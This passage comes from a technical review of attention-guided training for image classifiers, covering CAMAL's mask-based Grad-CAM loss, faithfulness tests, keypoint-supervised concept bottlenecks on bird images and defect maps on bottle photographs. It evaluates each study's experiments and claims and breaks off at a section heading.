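The losses used by Petryk and colleagues and by Nautiyal and colleagues only suppress attention in the wrong places, as Ross and colleagues' penalty does. They correspond to minimizing β without α. The table compares the two losses on five invented maps, again with cells 1 and 2 marked. Lower values are better.

| Map | Where the attention lies | β alone | β − α |
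|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Whole object | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | Half the object | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | Object and some background | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Background only | 1 | 1 |

β does not contain the values of cells 1 and 2, so its derivative with respect to them is zero. If the map misses half the object, or all of it, minimizing β gives the optimizer no reason to put attention back. Only the classification loss can do that.

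Hundal and colleagues checked this behavior by using altered masks in place of attention maps. They shifted, shrank or enlarged each mask by increasing amounts and recorded both losses. On the pet images, the rank correlation between the size of a shift and the loss was 0.98 for the β − α loss and 0.50 for the suppress-only loss. Shrinking the mask left the suppress-only loss constant, while both losses rose equally reliably as the mask grew. The experiment used no network, so it confirms what the formulas imply but does not show that either loss trains a better classifier.

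However, Petryk and colleagues trained classifiers with both approaches, using CLIP's maps as targets, and report that suppression worked a little better than matching the maps directly. One possible reason is that a suppress-only loss lets the classifier use any part of the object, which helps when the target is rough.

### One backward pass for a whole batch

Grad-CAM requires the gradient of each image's class score with respect to that image's feature maps. Computing the Grad-CAM maps one image at a time takes 32 extra backward passes for a batch of 32. Hundal and colleagues instead sum the 32 scores and run one backward pass from the sum. Because one image's score does not depend on another image's features, the derivative of the sum with respect to an image's features equals the derivative of that image's own score. The resulting maps are identical to those from 32 separate passes.

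The proof assumes that the network processes each image independently. Batch normalization, which ResNet and EfficientNet use, breaks this assumption during training because it rescales features using averages over the batch. The shortcut remains exact if the map comes from a point after the last batch normalization step. Training took up to 5% longer for ResNet and between 30% and 73% longer for the other networks. The trained classifiers run at their usual speed because the attention loss is used only during training.

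### Overlap on pets, flowers and ultrasound scans

Hundal and colleagues trained six networks that were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and EfficientNet-B0 are convolutional, ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-T are transformers, and MaxViT-T combines the two designs. The three datasets cover 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 102 kinds of flowers, and breast ultrasound scans labeled normal, benign or malignant. The formula for α divides by the area of the mask, so it does not cover normal scans, which have no lesion to mark.

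For each combination of network and dataset, they used ten-fold cross-validation, training ten times and testing on a different tenth of the images each time. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with training toward regions derived from CLIP. The table gives their results for the pet images, in percent. The CLIP-guided figures come from a separate set of runs.

| Network | IoU, ordinary | IoU, CLIP regions | IoU, masks | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CLIP regions | Accuracy, masks |
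|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10.8 | 2.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.7 | 3.8 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| EfficientNet | 8.8 | 4.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| ViT | 7.9 | 3.2 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| Swin | 8.9 | 5.1 | 73.4 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| MaxViT | 7.5 | 4.8 | 73.9 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The maps matched the masks more closely on new images. IoU rose significantly in all 18 combinations, to 70–81% on flowers and 34–44% on ultrasound scans.

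Networks with ordinary training can score low even when their attention is on the object, because Hundal and colleagues computed IoU using only map values above 0.7. Suppose an animal fills 20 cells of a 7 by 7 grid and the map exceeds 0.7 in two cells, both on the face. All of the retained attention is on the animal, but the IoU is 10%, about the same as for the ordinary ResNet. A loss that pushes every cell of the object toward 1 will score well on this measure. Some of the gain must therefore come from spreading attention over the object, and IoU cannot separate that from moving attention off the background.

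### Accuracy barely depends on matching the mask

Training with masks raised average accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations. The average gain over ordinary training across all 18 was 3.1 percentage points. The largest gains, 9 to 12 points, came in the three combinations where ordinary training had reached less than 73% accuracy. The gain was at most 2.3 points where ordinary training had exceeded 90%.

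Accuracy fell in two cases, from 86.6% to 84.0% for ViT on pets and from 98.6% to 98.2% for MaxViT on flowers. Hundal and colleagues used a one-sided significance test, which can detect improvements but not declines. The drop for ViT may be noise, because they trained the CAMAL networks twice, once for each comparison, and average accuracy for the same network and dataset differed by as much as 2.3 points between the two sets of runs.

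The results for the CLIP-guided networks show that little of the gain depended on the mask. Their accuracy was on average 1.9 points above ordinary training, although their IoU ranged from only 1.8% to 12.5% over the three datasets and was lower than with no attention loss in most of the pet and ultrasound comparisons. Compared directly with these networks, CAMAL was more accurate in nine combinations, less accurate in eight and tied in one.

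ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate with real masks on all three datasets, by 1.2 to 6.3 points. For the other four networks, the average difference was close to zero. An accurate target thus seems to have helped two of the six networks, but most of the average gain also appeared with targets that produced hardly any overlap with the object. Reduced overfitting would explain that pattern, but Hundal and colleagues did not include a control with random regions.

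These accuracy figures also cannot show whether the networks stopped using the background, because each test set comes from the same collection as the training set and shares its correlations between background and class.

Hundal and colleagues also applied the loss to reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn from rewards instead of labeled images. They trained five agents with each method on each of four tasks from ViZDoom, a test environment built on the video game *Doom*. Because there is no correct class, they computed the Grad-CAM map from the network's estimate of future reward. The map's overlap with the relevant objects rose significantly. Average reward also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The map explains the reward estimate and not the choice of action, so an agent could learn a better map without learning to act better.

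### Removal and insertion scores

For the faithfulness tests, Hundal and colleagues selected one test image per class in each fold. Both tests used zero as the fill.

| CAMAL compared with | Area under the removal curve | Area under the insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower (better) | 6.4% higher (better) |
| Training toward CLIP regions | 39% lower (better) | 35.3% higher (better) |

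The paper's abstract reports an improvement in faithfulness of more than 35%, but this is relative to CLIP-guided training. If CAMAL's scores were about the same in both comparisons, the figures imply that the removal score was about 42% worse with CLIP-guided training than with ordinary training, and the insertion score about 21% worse. Most of the reported gain therefore reflects how poor the CLIP-guided maps were. The gains over ordinary training, which are the relevant ones for judging masks, are modest.

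The CLIP-guided networks classified as well as the others but scored poorly because removing the pixels that their maps ranked highest reduced their confidence comparatively slowly. Evidently an attention loss can move a map away from the pixels that matter without harming the classifier.

In ResNet, the class score is the average of the weighted last-layer feature maps plus a constant. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map therefore shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the score, and the loss cannot move the map without changing which cells the score comes from. But earlier layers have already passed information across the image, so each last-layer cell can draw on most of the picture. A cell over the sofa can carry information about the cat, and vice versa. CLIP-guided training probably relied on the first possibility. The CAMAL loss does not rule out the second, so the map could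 match the mask while the decision still depends on the background.

### Why the scores may improve without a change in the decision

Hundal and colleagues tested each network with its own map, so the two sides of the comparison differ in both the network and the order of removal. A better score can therefore come from a change in the map alone. Model A from the earlier removal example, whose confidence depends mainly on cells 1 and 2, has a removal score of 0.29 when its map ranks the cells in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose that before training its map ranked cell 3 above cell 2, and that its confidence without cells 1 and 3 is 0.38. Its removal score would then have been 0.35. Correcting the map would improve the score by about 16%, slightly more than CAMAL's gain over ordinary training, without changing any prediction. The map would be more useful to people who read it, but the classifier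 would depend on spurious cues as much as before.

The shape of a map can also affect the score, even when the map contains no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) studied a version of the removal test that retrains the classifier on the damaged images. Removing half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels left the retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, while removing the same area as one random rectangle left it with 28%. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet blurring existing attention maps improved the removal score in 76 of 81 comparisons. CAMAL's maps form large connected regions, so they may benefit in the same way.

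This may not account for the whole gain. Hundal and colleagues did not retrain their networks after removing pixels. Song and colleagues found no clear effect from blurring Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth. The removal test can also favor concentrated maps, as in *Keeping Parts Honest*, where Grad-CAM scored 9.1% and a method that gives every pixel of a bird part the same value scored 17.2%.

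Filling the removed pixels with zeros adds further uncertainty. A flower-shaped gap still shows the flower's outline, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that, with a constant fill, the shape of the removed region carries a lot of information about the class. This would tend to keep confidence high and count against CAMAL in the removal test. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and Picard and colleagues found that networks often predict a class confidently even from such images.

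Differences between the networks also affect the scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two linear models that each add up four inputs, the first with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the second with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. All inputs are 1, so each model's weights are a perfectly faithful map. Yet removing the inputs from largest weight to smallest lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second, which relies mostly on one input. In experiments with language models, the best score that any order could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each model's score between the worst and best values possible for that model.

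A better control would separate the effect of the network from the effect of the map. Researchers could run the removal test on both the ordinary and the mask-trained network, removing pixels in the order given by each network's map, by the mask itself, and at random. If the ordinary network's confidence also fell faster with the mask-trained network's map than with its own, the gain would come from the map. If the mask-trained network lost more confidence than the ordinary one under the same order, after rescaling, its decision would depend more on those pixels. A second test could use the existing masks to paste each pet onto a new background. If the mask-trained network had learned to rely on the animal, it should lose less accuracy than the ordinary one.

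### Whole object or distinctive part

CAMAL is based on the assumption that a classifier should attend to the entire object. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that a network needs only part of an object to classify it, but they agree with those who consider it unsafe to rely on a few parts. This is a choice about what a classifier ought to use, and their experiments do not test it because no network had only part of the object as its target.

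In *From Attribution to Action* (AAAI 2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues object to segmentation as guidance for a different reason. Segmentation models divide up an image without reference to the classification task, so their masks can cover irrelevant regions. In one of the paper's examples, the mask for a picture of dogs mostly marks the surroundings. The paper's method instead trains a second network, the masker, together with the classifier. The masker learns to select a small, smooth region that makes the classifier confident when only that region is visible and unconfident when it is hidden. An attention loss then pulls the classifier's Grad-CAM map toward that region.

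In an ablation, Hong and colleagues compared targets on eight sets of images, four of everyday photographs and four from wildlife cameras. Masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, gave lower accuracy than no attention loss on six of the eight. Using each pixel's brightness as the target, which has no connection to the object, gave higher accuracy than SAM masks on six. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write that both kinds of external target improved performance. Their figures for AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the classes, are more favorable to SAM masks, which did better than no attention loss on four sets and worse on four. The learned masks gave higher accuracy than no attention loss on six.

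These results are evidence against using unchecked automatic masks. They are weaker evidence against the masks in the CAMAL experiments, which came with the datasets and outline the labeled animal, flower or lesion. The masker's weakness is that its target comes from the classifier's behavior. If a classifier recognizes boats by water, the region that best supports its prediction includes the water, and the attention loss would reinforce that spurious cue. When Hong and colleagues trained on one photograph collection and tested on another, their method beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 cases, so the problem is not universal.

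The same paper supports both highlighting the whole object and highlighting only part of it. It includes a proof that the best possible predictor with access to all of an object's features makes no more errors, on average, than the best one with access to only some. But the two do equally well if the remaining features add no information, as when a cat's face already identifies the breed. The proof also doesn't address how evenly a predictor should use the features available to it, so it does not justify a target of 1 at every point of the object. In a case study, Hong and colleagues praise a map for concentrating on a bird's head and beak.

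Suppress-only losses and Rao and colleagues' energy loss leave the question open, but β − α does not.

When the spurious cue lies on the object itself, part of the object can be a better target than the whole. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits whose color predicted the label in training but misled the network in testing. They segmented each digit with WeCLIP+, a model that uses CLIP, reduced the region to a thin band along its outline, and trained the attention map to match that band, at first without any classification loss. Accuracy reached 64.9%, compared with 0.1% for both ordinary training and Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. The outline also contains the misleading color, but training attention to match it favors features that respond to edges. Yang and colleagues did not report results for the whole digit region,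 so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the outline.

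## Bird keypoints as targets for part attention

Researchers can use keypoints to train a separate attention map for each part of an object. A common source of keypoints is CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 15 keypoints per image. Each image also has 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "white throat", so researchers can test whether a model that attends to the right part also predicts that part's attributes correctly.

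### Privileged pooling

Rodríguez, D'Aronco and colleagues (2020), in *Privileged Pooling*, added a branch to a ResNet-101 that produces 32 attention maps for each bird image. Fifteen of these maps each correspond to one keypoint. The target for each is a grid with a 1 at the keypoint and 0 elsewhere, or all zeros if the part is hidden. The attention loss is binary cross-entropy, so a cell with value a adds −log a to the loss if it contains the keypoint and −log(1 − a) otherwise. Because annotators do not always click the exact spot, the loss also compares coarser versions of the map and target. The other 17 maps have no target. The classification loss and a regularizer that discourages uniform maps shape them, so that the network can use regions no keypoint marks.

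Unlike Grad-CAM maps, these maps are part of the network's computation. The network multiplies its features by each map before pooling them into the vector it classifies. Even if all 15 supervised maps were perfect, the other 17 could bring in features from the background.

To isolate the effect of the keypoint loss, Rodríguez and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. With average pooling, the loss raised accuracy from 87.0% to 88.1% on CUB and from 61.7% to 65.2% on iBirds, a collection of less carefully framed photographs of the same species. With covariance pooling, a more elaborate method, the loss added only half a percentage point on each dataset.

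Rodríguez and colleagues also marked keypoints on 1,182 camera-trap photographs of animals, which took one day of student work. A network trained on these images reached 70.6% accuracy at camera locations absent from the training set, compared with 65.1% for an ordinary ResNet-101. New locations have new backgrounds, so the gain suggests that the network relied less on the background. But the ordinary network had no attention maps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the keypoints. They judged the attention maps only by eye.

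### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts human-named attributes, called concepts, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern networks. Its main attraction is that a person can correct the predicted concepts. If the model gives a high score to "white throat" and a birdwatcher sees that the throat is black, the birdwatcher can lower the score, and the species prediction will change.

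This is only useful if the score for "white throat" depends on the throat. Attributes and species are strongly correlated in CUB, so a network can predict throat color from a wing patch that identifies the species. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), integrated gradients applied to a trained network produced heatmaps for "wing pattern" that cover the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the heatmap methods tried in the paper highlighted the leg.

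### One attention query per body part

Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, addresses this problem with a model that has a separate attention map for each of 12 body parts. The 12 parts come from the 15 keypoints by averaging the left and right eyes, legs and wings. The model classifies an image in five steps:

1. DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer whose parameters stay fixed, divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and produces a vector for each.
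2. A small network, the gate, estimates whether each patch lies on the bird.
3. Each part has a query, a learned vector that the model compares with every patch to get that part's attention weights. The weighted sum of the (linearly transformed) patch vectors, after normalization, is the part's token.
4. Each of the 293 attributes that concern a part gets its score from that part's token and no other. The remaining 19 attributes, which describe size and overall shape, use a separate token with its own query.
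5. A linear classifier predicts the species from the 312 concept scores.

The attention weights for part p are a softmax, over all patches n, of

Sₚₙ = qₚ · kₙ / √d + log gₙ − ‖φₙ − μₚ‖² / 2σₚ²

The first term is large when the patch matches the query qₚ. Here kₙ is a linear projection of the patch vector, and d is the length of qₚ and kₙ. In the second term, gₙ is the gate's output, so a patch that the gate classifies as off the bird gets almost no weight. The third term favors patches whose grid position φₙ is near the part's usual position μₚ. The spread σₚ starts at 5 patches, so a patch 10 patches from μₚ initially gets about 14% of the weight it would have at μₚ. Training adjusts both μₚ and σₚ.

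The attention loss applies to the centroid of each map, which is the average patch position weighted by attention:

mₚ = Σₙ Aₚₙ φₙ

Here Aₚₙ is the attention weight of patch n. For every visible keypoint, the loss applies a smooth L1 penalty to the distance between mₚ and the keypoint. This penalty is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

A correct centroid does not guarantee a correct map. If half the attention lies ten patches to the left of the beak and half lies ten patches to the right, the centroid is exactly on the beak and the loss is zero. Ramachandram adds a small penalty on diffuse maps, which discourages this solution but does not rule it out. In a version with bounding boxes, adding the position term raised pointing accuracy from 36.4% to 52.2%, even though the average distance between centroid and keypoint hardly changed (1.07 patches before and 1.04 after).

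### Keypoints on 27 images

Ramachandram counts a map as correct if its highest point lies within one patch of the keypoint. This is a strict test because that area covers less than 1% of the grid. The table shows how the results depended on the number of training images with keypoints. In these runs, the gate learned from rough foreground maps computed from the DINOv3 patch vectors, with no bounding boxes.

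| Training images with keypoints | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy (top-1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

With 27 annotated images (0.5% of the training set), pointing accuracy reached three-quarters of its value with full annotation. Those images can include at most 27 of the 200 species, so the queries must have transferred to species without annotated images. This is probably because DINOv3's patch vectors already distinguish beaks from tails, so the loss only has to train each query to match the right kind of patch.

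The run with no annotated images still used some keypoint information, because the usual positions μₚ started from average keypoint locations. These starting positions kept the maps apart but did not put them on the right parts. In one example image, the beak and eye maps were close to their targets, but the wing map spread over most of the body and the tail and belly maps drifted toward the head.

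Ramachandram writes in the abstract that species accuracy stays "within a point" of a fully supervised baseline, whether the model is trained with every keypoint or none. But the model trained without keypoints scored 86.4%, about 2.5 points below the baseline's 88.95%. The claim holds for models trained with at least 27 annotated images.

The keypoint loss therefore improved classification, and nearly all of the improvement came with the first 27 images. Increasing the number of images from 27 to 5,394 raised pointing accuracy by another 17.6 points but species accuracy by only 0.4 points.

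Ramachandram also tried keypoints that a clustering algorithm had derived from the patch vectors, some of which landed on branches or fences. Two versions reached pointing accuracies of 10.8% and 21.4%. Their species accuracies were 85.0% and 86.7%, about the same as with no keypoint loss. Rough CLIP regions had produced most of the accuracy gain in the CAMAL comparison, but these poor targets produced almost none, which suggests that correct locations mattered here. However, each result comes from a single run, and Ramachandram did not test deliberately wrong keypoints. All the test photographs come from CUB, so the results cannot show whether the model had stopped using the background.

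### Joint and sequential training

Ramachandram normally trains the model in two stages. For the first 10 passes over the data, the model learns only the concepts and the attention maps. For the next 90, it also learns to predict the species. In this joint training, the classification loss can change the concept scores. In the sequential alternative, the concept scores stay fixed after the first stage and only the final classifier continues to learn.

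| Training | Concepts | Species accuracy | Pointing accuracy | Concept AUC | Calibration error | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 312 | 89.0% | 70.8% | 0.757 | 0.221 | 0.660 |
| Sequential | 312 | 77.1% | 64.2% | 0.779 | 0.020 | 0.321 |
| Joint | 112 | 82.8% | 70.4% | 0.797 | 0.213 | 0.716 |
| Sequential | 112 | 69.7% | 64.1% | 0.827 | 0.041 | 0.639 |

Concept AUC is the probability that an image with an attribute gets a higher score for it than an image without it. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of an attribute and how often annotators marked it. Mutual information measures how much knowing a single concept score reduces uncertainty about the species, averaged over all concepts.

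With joint training, the model recognized species better and its maps were closer to the keypoints, but it predicted attributes less well. Its predicted probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 2 after sequential training.

The explanation is concept leakage, which means that the scores carry information about the species beyond what their names describe. Suppose two sparrow species both have white throats, and the model gives one a "white throat" score of 0.97 and the other 0.81 (invented figures). A person would read both scores as "yes", but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. Many such small differences across 312 scores can identify a bird. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that rounding every score to yes or no may not be enough to prevent this.

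*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of leakage as how much more mutual information a predicted concept has with the class than the true concept label has. Ramachandram does not report the mutual information for the true labels, so it is unclear how much of the 0.660 or the 0.321 is leakage. But both runs use the same concepts, so the true-label value is the same for both and cannot explain the difference between the two scores.

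Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Ramachandram corrupted half of the concepts at random, the sequentially trained model lost nearly all its accuracy, while the jointly trained model was barely affected. The paper gives no figures for this test. If the jointly trained model's species predictions had depended on the named attributes, its accuracy should have dropped sharply when half of them were wrong. Its attention maps were in the right places more often than the sequential model's, but its decisions depended less on the concepts' intended meanings.

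Individual predictions fit this account. The model correctly identified a photograph of a lazuli bunting, with its attention on the bird's plumage. Its six highest-scoring concepts all described parts of the bird as blue, with a probability of 1.00, and all six disagreed with the CUB labels. Ramachandram attributes the disagreement to the color labels, which is plausible for a blue bird. For a Tennessee warbler, the model again identified the species and attended to the right parts, but it made three confident errors that Ramachandram attributes to how the model judges color.

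The joint run trained the attention maps for 100 passes, with the keypoint loss active throughout, while the sequential run trained them for only 10. This longer training, rather than the species labels, could explain joint training's 6.6-point advantage in pointing accuracy and some of the difference in calibration. A fairer comparison would continue training the sequential run's concepts and maps for another 90 passes without the classification loss.

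### Leakage without species labels

Sequential training does not remove leakage either. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers to predict the species from the annotators' labels for 112 attributes in each image. The best one reached 37.5% accuracy. Ramachandram's sequential model reached 69.7% with 112 concepts, although no species label had influenced its concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a score can express degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label cannot. Even so, the 32-point gap suggests that the sequential scores also carry much information beyond the named attributes.

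In Koh and colleagues' original experiments on CUB, joint training had a much smaller advantage, with 80.1% accuracy against 75.7% for sequential training. This may be because Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, while Ramachandram used separate labels for each image. When the attributes are the same across a species, a model can predict them all correctly by recognizing the species first, so species information enters the concept scores even in sequential training.

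*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage on the grounds that a list of concepts is almost never complete, so a model restricted to one will be inaccurate. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model that used the concepts alone. Correcting the first model's concepts still improved its predictions, which Espinosa Zarlenga achieved by adding a loss term that trains the model to predict the right species when it receives the correct concepts.

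Ramachandram's training has no such term, and the paper describes a drop in accuracy when correct values replace the predicted concepts. Noise in the CUB labels may contribute, but we would also expect a drop if the classifier had learned to use the scores as clues to the species, since a correction overwrites those clues. This kind of leakage is harmful for a user who wants to correct the model.

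### What the routing guarantees

Ramachandram describes the link from parts to concepts as a structural guarantee. The model copies the throat token into every throat concept, so changing the wing token cannot change the score for "white throat", no matter how the model was trained. The species prediction depends on the image only through the 312 concept scores. If someone edits a score, the classifier's weights show exactly how each species score will change.

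The models with 8.0% and 70.4% pointing accuracy have the same routing, so the routing does not determine where the throat query attends. In both models, "white throat" depends only on the throat token. Without the keypoint loss, that token may come mostly from the head or the wing. Even with the loss, the token is a weighted sum over all the patches, and the highest point of the map may account for only part of it.

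The routing also does not limit what a patch vector contains. DINOv3 exchanges information among all the patches before the throat query is applied. In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) found that in its predecessor, DINOv2, the vector for an unchanged patch changes when the surrounding image does. A throat patch can therefore carry information about the wings, the species or the branch behind the bird. The attention loss cannot increase this mixing, because DINOv3's parameters are fixed, but the concept scores can use the information already mixed in. The 19 size and shape concepts are even less constrained, since their query can attend anywhere on the bird.

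Saralajew and colleagues measured how much this kind of context matters by changing the network that supplies the features. They trained models on concepts only, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. With a standard ResNet-50, whose features draw on most of the image, the classifier was right in 72% of cases. With BagNet-33, whose features each depend on a square of 33 by 33 pixels, it was right in 43%. Joint training of the BagNet model raised this to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Changing the network may alter more than the size of the region, but the drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information had come from outside the local patch.

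When every image of a species had the same labels, the BagNet model often predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head, the most distinctive part of many birds, even though its features were local. A keypoint loss addresses this problem. Combining it with local features would come closer to what the routing is meant to achieve, though very small patches make some attributes harder to recognize.

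Covering a body part directly tests whether a model's concepts for that part depend on seeing it. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this with an ordinary concept bottleneck model on CUB. Covering the relevant part changed concept scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. In one example, the model predicted the same tail color with the tail hidden. But in Saralajew and colleagues' BagNet model, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. Ramachandram reports no such test, so it is unknown whether hiding a bird's throat would change the part model's throat concepts more than hiding its tail.

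## Bottle defects, where one map is trained and another is measured

CAMAL trains and scores the same kind of map, so its overlap figures cannot show whether the loss changed the classifier's features in general or only the map it was applied to. One way to find out is to apply the loss to one map and score another. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues did this with photographs of glass bottles. They trained the channel mean, the unweighted average of a layer's feature maps, to match masks of the defects, and then scored Grad-CAM as well.

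### A loss for three kinds of image

The photographs come from the bottle category of MVTec-AD, a benchmark for industrial inspection. This category has 229 images of intact bottles and 63 of broken or contaminated ones, each with a mask marking the defect. The networks only have to decide whether a bottle is defective. In half of the runs, the training data also included 60 synthetic images of defective bottles from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These have no masks because the generator does not output the defect's location.

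The attention loss therefore takes three forms, where Â is the channel mean rescaled to between 0 and 1, and M is the mask.

- For a real defective bottle, it is the mean squared error between Â and M, plus 0.5 × (1 − cos(Â, M)).
- For an intact bottle, it is 0.3 times the average of Â.
- For a synthetic image, it is zero.

The cosine between the map and the mask is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. The four-cell map (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) becomes (1, 0.14, 0, 0) after rescaling. If cells 1 and 2 are defective, the squared error is 0.184 and the cosine is 0.8, so the loss is 0.184 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.284.

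The cosine term matters most for small defects. Suppose a crack fills 2 cells of a 7 by 7 grid and the map has a single peak in a different cell. Only 3 of the 49 cells are wrong, so the squared error is 0.06, but the cosine term adds 0.5.

The term for intact bottles is meant to discourage strong activations where there is nothing to find. It cannot do this directly, because the rescaling gives every map a maximum of 1, so halving all the activations leaves the term unchanged. The network can reduce the term only by making the map more sharply peaked or perfectly flat.

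### Two maps from the same networks

Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues trained each of four ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks with and without synthetic images, with and without the attention loss, and with five random seeds, making 80 models in total. For each seed, they held out a different 15% of the defective images and scored the maps only on the real images in that set. This left 9 images per seed without synthetic data and 11 or 12 with it.

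The table gives pixel-AUROC (0.5 is chance) before and after adding the attention loss. Each p-value comes from a paired test over the five seeds.

| Network | Training images | Channel mean (trained) | p | Grad-CAM (not trained) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | Real | 0.552 → 0.582 | 0.051 | 0.749 → 0.753 | 0.526 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Real and synthetic | 0.531 → 0.627 | 0.005 | 0.752 → 0.772 | 0.323 |
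| MobileNetV2 | Real | 0.563 → 0.585 | 0.020 | 0.623 → 0.623 | 0.993 |
| MobileNetV2 | Real and synthetic | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.238 | 0.696 → 0.703 | 0.714 |
| ResNet50 | Real | 0.464 → 0.550 | 0.008 | 0.543 → 0.579 | 0.044 |
| ResNet50 | Real and synthetic | 0.454 → 0.509 | 0.023 | 0.485 → 0.537 | 0.024 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Real | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.877 → 0.877 | 0.937 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Real and synthetic | 0.629 → 0.503 | 0.217 | 0.680 → 0.661 | 0.157 |

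The trained map improved significantly in four of the eight settings, but Grad-CAM improved significantly only in the two with ResNet50. With EfficientNetB0 and synthetic images, the trained map gained 0.096 and Grad-CAM gained 0.020, about a fifth as much. With MobileNetV2 and real images, the trained map improved significantly but Grad-CAM did not change.

We would expect this pattern if training partly fitted one readout. As in the four-cell example, the optimizer can raise the channel mean over a defect by changing feature maps that the classifier hardly uses, and Grad-CAM gives those maps little weight. An improvement in the trained map alone may therefore show only that training fitted that map.

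However, five seeds are too few to distinguish no transfer from a moderate amount. For EfficientNetB0 with synthetic images, the reported effect sizes imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.03 to 0.07 for the gain in Grad-CAM and 0.05 to 0.14 for the gain in the trained map.

ResNet50 is the only exception, and a weak one. Its channel mean started below 0.5, ranking defects slightly lower than the rest of the image, and training raised it to chance or a little above. ResNet50 was also by far the worst classifier. With synthetic images and the attention loss, it detected only 13% of the held-out defective bottles, so a better Grad-CAM map is of limited use there.

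The guided map was also worse than one already available without guidance. In EfficientNetB0 with synthetic images, Grad-CAM scored 0.752 without any attention loss, while the trained channel mean scored 0.627. PatchCore, which learns what normal patches look like from intact bottles alone, scored 0.983. An engineer who only wants to find the defects has little reason to train a classifier's attention map.

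### Classification and the limits of the data

Classification did not change significantly for any network. EfficientNetB0's F1 score fell from 0.888 to 0.878 with real images and from 0.902 to 0.886 when the training data included synthetic ones. MobileNetV2's F1 rose from 0.844 to 0.878 with real images, but the share of defects it detected rose only from 0.867 to 0.889, which is one more detection out of 45 (9 defective images in each of five runs). A test this small could easily miss a real gain or loss. ResNet50's scores fell in both settings, and its F1 fell from 0.314 to 0.189 with synthetic images included.

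The small samples also affect the map scores. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests and describe the individual significance results as exploratory. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require p below 0.003 for the table's 16 tests, and none of the results meets that. For the eight tests of the trained map alone, the threshold would be 0.006, and only EfficientNetB0 with synthetic images would pass.

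Another complication is that the diffusion model had learned from all 63 defective photographs, including those later held out, so the synthetic images may have carried some information about the test images into training. This applies equally with and without the attention loss, so it should not favor either. It is a bigger problem for the claim that masks and synthetic images reinforce each other. In EfficientNetB0, synthetic images alone lowered the trained map's score from 0.552 to 0.531, masks alone raised it to 0.582, and the two together raised it to 0.627. But the settings with and without synthetic images also differed in their held-out photographs and in how heavily the loss weighted defective bottles. The other two networks that responded to the loss showed no significant interaction between masks and synthetic images.

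The five researchers also used the held-out images to decide when to stop training, based on classification loss rather than map quality. All the photographs show one product from one benchmark. The researchers work at a company, Actual Reality Technologies, and present the method as useful for manufacturing, but they also report the results that count against it, including PatchCore's large lead and the method's failure on ConvNeXt.

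### Why ConvNeXt did not respond

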